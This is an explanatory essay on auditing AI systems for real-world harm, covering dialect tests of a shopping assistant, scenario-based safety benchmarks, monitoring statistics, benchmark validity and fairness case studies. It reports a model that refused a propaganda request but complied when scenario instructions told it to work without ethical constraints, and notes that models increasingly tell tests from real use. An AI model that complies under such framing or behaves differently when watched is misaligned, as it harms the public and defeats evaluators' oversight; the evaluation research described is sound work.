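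Most employers publish neither an audit report nor a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of these employers had open jobs within the city's jurisdiction, and the researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates among them. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

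The city was not well placed to find out either. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement for the two years to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP identified one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

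DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, says the department has more money and staff than before and a new Research and Analytics Division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's targets. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not fix the missing data or the lack of a threshold.

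### Paired tests

Selection rates compare different people, so if the tool advances fewer women than men, the tool may be the cause, or the women who applied may have had less experience. A paired test rules out the second explanation by changing one trait and keeping everything else the same, as social scientists do in audit studies of employers.

Pairing also needs less data, for the same reason that comparing two benchmark runs question by question needs less. An auditor who submits each CV to the screening assistant under two names can see which CVs lost a recommendation under the second name and which gained one.

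Changing only one feature of an input is difficult. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a set of tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had paired with translations into standard American English. The translators had corrected punctuation and removed emoticons, as instructed, but had also often removed swear words, which they were mostly told to keep. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more common swear words than the translation. A model that responds badly to the originals might therefore be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

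Harvey and colleagues instead used a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists. They tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, on questions Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. The program turned each question into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also kept the standard version and made less formal copies of all six, first in lower case, then without punctuation, then with typing errors. This gave them 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's mobile app, clearing the chat each time.

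A product answer counted as correct if Rufus pointed to relevant text on the product's page. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. Many of the errors involved a missing verb. When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the question left the verb out, as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, Rufus was wrong 69% of the time (25 of 36). It searched for other jackets instead of answering.

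The prompts were variants of a few product questions, so the 69% is imprecise, but the gap is too large for imprecision to explain. The finding is also specific enough to act on. Amazon's engineers could train Rufus on questions that omit the verb and then run the same prompts again. If they had learned only that Rufus serves some shoppers worse, they would still have had to find the cause.

The study does not establish how many shoppers get wrong answers, because Harvey and colleagues chose the prompts rather than sampling what shoppers type. They also caution that program-generated text can reveal bias against writing in a dialect, but not against the people who speak it, who may write to a chatbot quite differently. Some of the "Chicano English" prompts were identical to the standard ones. Harvey and colleagues say the better method is to collect messages from speakers of each dialect,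 which takes more time and money than many outside auditors have.

Entering prompts by hand is slow, so Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus from another model, GPT-4o-mini, and a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. Given identical prompts, the copy and Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not test whether its answers were right. An auditor working from a copy of the debt assistant would have the same problem, because the copy would lack access to the charity's guidance pages.

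### Simulated conversations

People seldom ask for debt advice in a single, complete question. They may paste in a letter, correct themselves and mention a second court claim five messages later. Auditors use simulations to try to reproduce such conversations. A model may play the user and reply turn by turn, or the auditor may write the documents and earlier messages in advance and test only the audited system's final answer.

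*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) mainly used prepared material. It tested 18 models, starting with 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Each model was given each item as published and then in four variations: in other words, in a more or less formal style, in another framing, such as a request for a list of steps, and with a request to reconsider its answer. Finally, another model wrote a scenario around the request, with up to 1,000 words of standing instructions and up to 1,500 words of background, such as invented memos and earlier messages.

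Emmerson and colleagues scored responses out of 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. On average, the four simpler variations moved no model's score by more than 3.5 points from its score on the published items. The scenarios had much larger effects. Eleven models did worse and seven did better, with DeepSeek V4 Pro falling from 72 to 52 and GPT-5.6 Sol rising from 80 to 88. A developer that tests a model only on bare requests could therefore overestimate or underestimate how safely it behaves in a product.

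Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to build an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. It outlined such a system when the request came in a scenario, from a political consultant who attached a strategy memo. Emmerson and colleagues had told the scenario writer to leave out rules of good conduct, so that the test would not give away the right answer, but the generated standing instructions went further and told the model to work without ethical constraints. The model may have complied because of that instruction rather than the realistic setting.

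They therefore asked a person to compare 96 rewritten items with the originals, without knowing which variation had produced each one. The person judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but among the manipulation items, only half of the paraphrases and style changes did. Two model judges scored responses where a benchmark had no fixed answer key. Their agreement with human raters (kappas of 0.78 and 0.79) was close to the agreement between the two humans (0.82). Those comparisons covered fewer than 100 responses, too few to reveal whether the judges wrongly flag a small share of acceptable responses, which matters when real failures are rare.

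When Emmerson and colleagues counted only the lowest score each item received across its variations, the models' totals fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of that fall comes from the scoring method, because adding variations tends to lower the minimum even if the model stays the same. Requiring 16 correct answers in a row tends to lower a benchmark score for the same reason. The lowest score can help auditors choose which items to inspect and compare models tested under the same conditions, but it does not measure how often users receive unsafe answers.

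Simulation alone can't give that rate, because the auditor chooses how often each situation occurs. For the debt assistant, simulation is most useful for finding situations that lead to wrong answers. The auditor could write 200 conversations in which a person mentions a second court letter late, writes in poor English or panics, and see which of these situations lead the assistant to give wrong deadlines. The auditor could then use a sample of real logs to estimate how often those situations come up.

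### Continuous monitoring

A result from March may be out of date by June because developers update models, companies rewrite instructions and people find new uses. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors work continuously. The auditor states a constraint, such as "no more than 0.5% of debt conversations end in a harmful failure", keeps estimating the risk that the system is violating it, and intervenes when that risk passes an agreed threshold. Their paper is a position statement that offers a way to frame the task and reports no new experiment.

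One method they recommend, *Conformal Fairness*, applies to programs that assign labels, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable". A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels instead of one, large enough to include the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The auditor then uses held-back cases to check whether the program meets a fairness constraint across groups. The guarantee requires new cases to be *exchangeable* with the held-back ones, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the cases alone which came first. A sudden change in who uses the service would break that condition. The method would also suit the screening assistant better than free-written debt advice, which has no short list of possible labels.

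Simpler monitoring can also go wrong, mainly because repeated testing produces false alarms. A company that tests fresh data every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. After a few false alarms, staff may stop responding. The company can set a stricter threshold or use statistical tests designed for checking results as they arrive. Vadlamani and colleagues cite some of these tests.

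For the debt service, the company might have people check 2,000 random debt conversations each month. At the assumed failure rate of 0.5%, they would find ten failures on average. Suppose the company investigates whenever they find 18 or more. If the rate stays the same, this will happen by chance in about 1.4% of months, or roughly once every six years. If an update doubles the rate to 1%, the company has about a 70% chance of noticing in the first month and 91% within two. Until the company notices, the assistant would give about 300 extra harmful answers a month. To notice sooner, the company must check more conversations or accept more false alarms.

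Reviewers can count wrong answers immediately, but not their consequences. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the true outcome may arrive late or never. For example, a court might enter judgment weeks after the chat, so the monthly count measures potential rather than actual harm.

The overall rate of harmful failure can also rise when the assistant has not changed. If debt conversations grew from 6% to 12% of the total and customer service shrank by the same amount, the rate would rise from 0.084% to 0.113%, or by about a third. An engineer looking only at the overall rate might search for a fault in the latest update. Tracking each use separately would show that the four rates had stayed the same and that more people were asking about debt.

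## Do statistical measures track the harms people suffer?

An auditor can estimate a failure rate precisely and still learn little about harm if the failures counted are not the ones that hurt people. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale has high construct validity for weight but low construct validity for health.

A model can do well on a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, describes a model that seemed to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately but was detecting the chest drains doctors insert to treat them. It was therefore often finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Testing it on more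 X-rays of the same kind would have narrowed the margin of error without exposing the problem.

### From a number to a harm

Five links connect an auditor's measurements to the harm a person suffers, and each can fail. They might look like this for the debt service.

| Link | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Whether answers about court claims are correct | A correct answer may be too hard to follow |
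| Measure | Share of answers that match the charity's fact sheet | An answer can match the sheet and omit a form |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% of answers wrong | The company may pick a figure it already meets |
| Hazard | More than 0.5% of answers wrong | The average may look fine while one group gets much worse answers |
| Harm | A person loses a case by default | An adviser may catch the error, or the person may miss the deadline anyway |

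Even an accurate count of wrong answers may not track harm. In the earlier example, 60 people a month got the wrong court deadline and 15 of them missed the real one. Suppose 30 of the 60 had an adviser who caught the mistake, and the 15 who missed their deadline were all among the other 30. An update that corrected only the answers to people with advisers would halve the error rate but prevent no missed deadlines.

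Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used.

Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures from 257 computing papers, looking for the links between measures and harms. Their main search covered January 2017 to August 2023. They sorted the measures by 11 ethical principles. Fairness (46%), transparency (21%), privacy (14%) and trust (11%) accounted for about 90% of them, and dignity, responsibility, sustainability and four other principles shared the rest. Some 57% of the measures examined the model, 43% its outputs and 25% how users interact with those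 outputs. A measure could count under more than one heading.

They found no measures of interpersonal harm that covered violence or abuse that technology makes easier. Such abuse would include fake nudes of classmates, which featured in the study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

Only 213 measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers discussed where to set the threshold. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm a user experienced. For example, the HONEST score measures the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, but not how those completions affected the people who read them.

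The finding does not prove that the measures are unrelated to harm, because researchers may not have looked for a link. The search also ended before many of today's uses of chatbots were common, and it left out research published outside computing. But a company that adopts one of these measures cannot assume that anyone has checked whether a better score means less harm.

### Five benchmarks for one concept

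If several benchmarks measure the same concept, their results should largely agree. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this with five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, which consists of the model judge, its instructions, and its scale. They collected responses from 13 open models to all the prompts and had every scorer mark every response.

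The share of responses counted as unsafe can depend heavily on the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses to its prompts unsafe, while the scorer from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, marked only about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer checks for specific harmful details. A reader who saw only one of these percentages could easily attribute it to the models rather than to the choice of scorer.

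Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer usually moved the results more than changing the prompts, with a typical spread of 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Rankings were stable at the extremes, with Google's Gemma 2 always among the three safest models. But one model that its developers had adapted for finance, the kind a company might well consider for a debt service, moved across nine rank positions.

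The two researchers also checked construct validity directly, using a method that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. If different benchmarks' fraud scores measure fraud, they should agree with each other more than with the same benchmarks' scores for other harms. Only four of ten harm categories met this standard. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. One plausible reason is that a reader can usually tell from the text alone whether a response would help a fraudster, whereas whether it invades someone's privacy depends on who that person is and what is already public.

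A single score can also combine several tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested whether one general tendency to refuse could explain models' responses to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Several tendencies predicted the responses far better than one. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore differ in which requests they refuse.

Ability tests have similar problems. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, nearly all of which had weaknesses in how they defined a concept, measured it or supported their claims. Agreement between benchmarks would not show that they measure a concept well, because they can all have the same flaw.

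### The same advice for different people

One such blind spot is the person who receives the answer. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested whether a model judge would rate the same advice differently when given information about the user. The researchers started with 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, and used models to pick out those that asked for advice and turn them into general questions, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. They kept six questions on each of eight themes and put them to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

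The researchers also recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice. These professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each by 14 factors, including income, debts, health and family situation. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once. The researchers selected three profiles at each level for every theme, 72 in all.

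For each response, OpenAI's o3 model then rated how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the response guarded against it, and combined these ratings into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The model received only the question and the response in one condition, and also the profile of the person asking in the other. The table gives the average scores for highly vulnerable users.

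| Model | Money, judge without profile | Money, judge with profile | Health, judge without profile | Health, judge with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. For low-vulnerability users, the score rose slightly when the judge saw the profile. For the middle group, it changed little on money and fell by half a point to one point on health.

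In one example, the question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and the response recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. That is ordinary advice for many adults, but the profile described a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and such tracking could trigger a relapse. The response did tell people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only after all the instructions.

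A user might mention something like this in the question, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. In one version, ten professionals per theme had ranked the facts by importance for safe advice. In the other, 100 regular users of AI models per theme had ranked the facts by how likely they would be to mention them.

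The extra facts helped, but not enough. With five facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between the two judges' scores shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 on money, and from about 2.2 to 1.4 on health. Using one group's ranking rather than the other's made no significant difference, because the two groups mostly chose the same facts. But users may disclose less in a real conversation than they predict in a survey, and the experiment did not let the assistant ask follow-up questions, which a good adviser would ask.

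The size of the drop from 5 to 3 is less certain than its direction. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. They also allowed only the judge with the profile to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with strong resources. If the judge always applied this rule, it would account for about half of the drop and all of the rise among the least vulnerable users. The professionals were asked to imagine clients whom unsafe advice could hurt, so these profiles do not represent typical users.

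Nobody acted on the advice, so the experiment measured only how hazardous a model judged it to be. The experiment still gives a good reason to doubt any safety score that assumes an average user. The anorexia example does not depend on the model's judgment, since a doctor could see the danger by reading the profile and the response together.

### Two definitions of fairness in the COMPAS dispute

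In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, both sides knew whom the scores affected but chose different measures of fairness. ProPublica compared false positive rates across racial groups, while the developer relied on calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in each group.

In an invented example, a tool that marks each defendant as high-risk or low-risk passes one test and fails the other.

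| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Marked high-risk | 600 | 400 |
| Marked high-risk and reoffend | 420 of 600 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Marked low-risk and reoffend | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Do not reoffend but marked high-risk | 180 of 500 (36%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |

The tool is calibrated, because each mark means the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Yet people who do not reoffend are almost twice as likely to get a high-risk mark in group A as in group B. Suppose the developer changed the tool so that, in both groups, it marked 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else as high-risk. A high-risk mark would then mean a 78% chance of reoffending in group A and 70% in group B, so the tool would no longer be calibrated. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy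 both definitions.

The false positive rate comes closer than calibration to the harm ProPublica had in mind, a person losing their freedom because of a wrong prediction. Calibration matters to a judge who needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. But neither measure includes how long anyone spent in custody or whether the judge followed the score. Both also depend on official records, which show who was caught again rather than who offended again. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded reoffending rate will be higher even if the two groups behave identically.

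A harm assessment could establish what people lost in jobs, housing or time with their children because of a high-risk score. This would help a court choose between the definitions, though the court would still have to weigh those losses against the risk of further crimes.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out a harm that neither definition covers. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant could not contest how his sex had affected his high-risk score, because the tool's weights were a trade secret. The court upheld his sentence and required only a written warning to judges about the scores.

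### Three kinds of failure in 28 deployments

COMPAS is one of 28 cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected from education, software, health care and law. They argue that in each case a system did well on a convenient measure but failed people in practice. They sort most of the failures into three overlapping types.

*Proxy displacement* happens when people treat something easy to measure as if it were the thing they care about. Programmers commonly judge an AI coding tool by whether its code passes a set of tests, but such tests may not detect security weaknesses. In one study, about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot completed contained a known type of security weakness. Mondal and Bhardwaj also give the example of an algorithm that used patients' health-care costs as a measure of their medical need.

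*Temporal collapse* means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. Some mental health chatbots reduced users' symptoms over two or three weeks, but reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of longer-term benefit. A debt charity would have the same problem if it asked people to rate its assistant at the end of a chat, before the court had ruled on their cases.

*Distributional concealment* occurs when a good average hides bad results for some people. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite the example of SafeRent, a company that scored prospective tenants from 200 to 800. Its scoring system allegedly ignored housing vouchers, which cover about 73% of the rent on average, and gave Black and Hispanic applicants lower scores. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would stop issuing automatic "approve" or "decline" recommendations for many voucher holders.

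The three types are a useful checklist, but the collection cannot show how often measures fail. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they chose the cases, and they give the number as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Some entries describe a worry rather than a result, such as the suggestion that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken memory. In the main text, they report that a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases, but in their table they describe its performance in outside testing as "high or reasonable". Several of the tools are older prediction systems, although the paper's argument is about generative AI.

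### Systems that adapt to each user

All these cases depend on the auditor being able to test roughly the same system that people use. But an assistant that remembers past conversations may answer the same question differently for each person. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that existing audits, both simulated tests and studies with communities, can miss the resulting harms. She limits the argument to harms that users can notice and report, and sets aside cases that almost everyone would condemn, such as slurs.

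Cha identifies three assumptions behind many audits. The first is that auditors can specify harm outside real use, for instance by sending prompts from a new account with no history. The second is that members of a group experience harm in the same way. She cites a study in which a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names associated with Black people. Some of those users might welcome the suggestion and others might find it insulting. The third is that harm stays the same over time. But a person who at first enjoys recommendations based on their background may later see them as stereotyping.

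Consulting communities only once, during the system's design, does not remove these problems. A few participants may also come to speak for a whole group, which can hide disagreement within the group and leave out its less powerful members.

In theory, the assistant could learn what each person finds harmful. Cha replies that people whose needs differ from the system's defaults would then have more work, because they would have to keep correcting it. They would also have to reveal more about themselves. A woman with a violent partner might have to tell the debt assistant about the violence to stop it from suggesting that she discuss her debts with him.

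Cha would instead let users mark a harmful response during the conversation and, if they wish, explain why. They could also see how others had described similar problems and accept, change or reject those descriptions. This could reveal harms that no auditor had thought to test for. But it would not give a failure rate, because users would choose whether to report. A company could also ignore the reports.

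This position paper includes no new experiment, so it does not establish how common these harms are. Existing methods could probably close some of the gap. An auditor could build several accounts with different histories, ask each the same questions, and repeat the test after some months. Reproducing how a real person's reaction changes would be much harder, and neither approach would help a job applicant who never sees the assistant's output.

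### Can better measures close the gap?

Defenders of statistical testing can reply that a poor measure is a reason to build a better one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results partly support them, since the JailbreakBench scorer, which has a strict standard, gave the most stable results across different sets of prompts. But a stable measure can still miss the harm, because a scorer that checks only for specific harmful details would probably pass the weight-loss advice every time.

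Yu and colleagues propose another improvement, which is to weight benchmark results by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their printed results for violence and sexual content do not match the figures they started from, so the last column below gives recalculated results for all four categories.

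| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Requests answered per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates for hate and sexual content differ by about ten percentage points, but the model would answer about 130 times as many sexual requests as hate requests. Counting answered requests gives a better estimate of exposure than the refusal rate does, provided that the model refuses real requests about as often as it refuses the benchmark's. But this count also ranks self-harm last, even though a single bad answer there could contribute to a death. An auditor would still have to judge how severe each type of harm is, which no refinement of the refusal rate can measure.

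Mondal and Bhardwaj welcome harder and more up-to-date benchmarks, but they argue that making a benchmark harder will not turn a measure of cost into a measure of need. Better measures therefore work well once somebody has identified the right harm and checked that the measure tracks it. For the debt service, the company could check whether people who got a wrong deadline lost by default more often than similar people who got the right one.

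The second reply is that auditors can add context to their tests, as Kempermann and colleagues did when they gave the judge a profile. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate output from its longer-term effects on people and argue that benchmarks mainly measure the output. They suggest going further by first asking affected people and other stakeholders what matters in a particular setting. Testers would then try to make the system fail, and field tests would show how often the same failures occur in regular use.

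Mondal and Bhardwaj would measure what people can do before and after using a system, and report the change separately for each group. They would also compare people working with and without the AI, since people's skills may change for reasons unrelated to it.

Adding context works best when the auditor already knows which circumstances matter. With 14 factors and only three levels for each, there are almost 4.8 million possible profiles, so the auditor has to choose a few, and it is sensible to base that choice on a harm assessment. Even a realistic test may mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Field tests come closest to real outcomes, but they expose people to the errors under study. In a field test of the debt service,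 an adviser would need to check each answer before anyone relied on it.

A third reply, supported by strong evidence, is that harm assessments have validity problems of their own. The coders in the study of incidents involving children reached only moderate agreement on harm categories. The professionals in Kempermann and colleagues' study also differed in how they ranked the facts that matter for safe advice. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits.

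Experts can also misread a case. Kempermann and colleagues describe a delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt who asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. They object to the advice to put the money into savings, where it would earn less than his debt costs him. But the response recommended this only while he decided what to do, and its next step was to pay off high-interest debt. Whether the advice would have harmed him depends on whether he read as far as that step and how long he waited before paying off the debt.

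This reply works against anyone who treats a harm assessment as the correct answer and checks the statistics against it. But an interviewer's mistakes do not make a weak measure, such as a refusal rate, track harm any better. Some evidence of harm also depends much less on judgment. For example, a court's register shows who lost a case by default, regardless of how an assessor or a model judge would have rated the advice.

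## What has happened when both methods were applied to the same system?

Auditors have rarely used both methods on the same system, but both kinds of evidence exist for three systems that score people. A US health-care algorithm seemed fair until researchers compared its scores with patients' medical records. A child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania seemed likely to widen racial gaps until researchers looked at how caseworkers used its scores. In Amsterdam, a council representing benefit recipients told the city to stop work on a welfare-fraud model, but the city continued for another 20 months before dropping the project. Each of these tools makes predictions for a single purpose, so they were easier to audit than the assistant in the four-use example.

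### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. Patients with a risk score above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and a doctor considered whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th.

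The researchers had unusually complete information about the system. They could link the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's health-care costs in the coming year.

Black and white patients with similar scores had about the same costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The algorithm therefore met the calibration standard that the developer of COMPAS relied on, and an auditor who tested only its cost predictions would have passed it.

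But the medical records showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The gap arose because US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as poor transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it accurately predicted costs that reflected unequal care.

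The researchers estimated how many places Black patients had lost because of this by simulating a selection without the gap in health. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation that produced the 46.5% relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, nevertheless present the figure as what would have happened if the developer had replaced cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, the differences were smaller.

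| What the new algorithm predicted | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the algorithm's target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the algorithm better at finding sick patients but worse at finding high-cost ones, so a hospital would have to decide which group the programme was for.

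Doctors could have corrected the algorithm's choices but hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9%.

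The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still working on a version for general use.

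In this case, the evidence from the setting was diagnoses and blood tests, and nobody interviewed patients. These records are much more direct evidence of harm than costs are. The study establishes that people who missed a place lost a chance of extra care, but it did not follow them to see whether they became sicker. Interviews might have raised doubts about the target sooner, because a patient who can't get time off work to see a doctor costs her insurer less without being any healthier.

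The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues based on work with dozens of organisations, compares the cost algorithm with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Oximeters measure the right thing but are less accurate in Black patients, which a routine comparison of accuracy by group can reveal. No routine check will reveal that an algorithm is accurately predicting the wrong thing, because somebody first has to state what it should predict and compare that with what it does predict. In the work behind the guide, wrong targets were far more common than the oximeter's problem.

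### A child-welfare tool and the people who used it

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-welfare worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means the county will investigate the family. Since 2016, workers have been able to consult a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. An unnecessary investigation can be traumatic for a family, and failing to investigate can leave a child in danger.

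*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Shortly before the researchers were due to present the paper, the county told them that it used different data for its own analysis and that one of their variables sometimes misidentified children. Within ten days, they had rerun every calculation on new data and published an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected rates for reports where workers had a choice.

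| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

An auditor who had only the tool's scores would have estimated a racial gap of 17.9 percentage points. The gap in actual decisions was 7.1 points, so examining those decisions reduced the estimated harm by more than half.

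The simulated gap is based on a rule the county never used, which was to investigate every child the tool rated as high-risk. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 58% of all the children, a higher rate than workers chose for either group. The gap would have been smaller, at 11.7 points, if the county had investigated only children at the tool's top level, labelled "mandatory". This is still larger than the workers' gap, so the choice of rule explains only part of the difference.

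Workers using the tool had a much smaller gap than the tool alone, but almost the same gap as workers before the tool arrived (first row of the table). On these figures, the workers kept the tool from widening the gap, but most of the earlier gap remained.

Interviews with workers suggested how they did this. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post about the research, reports that most workers said they had not set out to reduce disparities. They looked at the family's whole situation and used records to understand it, without automatically counting past problems against the parents. In one case, a worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. Researchers could not have inferred this explanation from screening rates alone, though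 people do not always know why they decide as they do.

The statistics were also corrected using knowledge from the setting. The new data covered 35,697 children instead of 51,750, and two of the original results no longer held.

| Result | Original analysis | Corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the racial gap when workers used the tool, compared with the tool alone | 11 points | 10.8 points |
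| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Change in screening rates after the tool arrived | Up about 10 points | No noticeable change |

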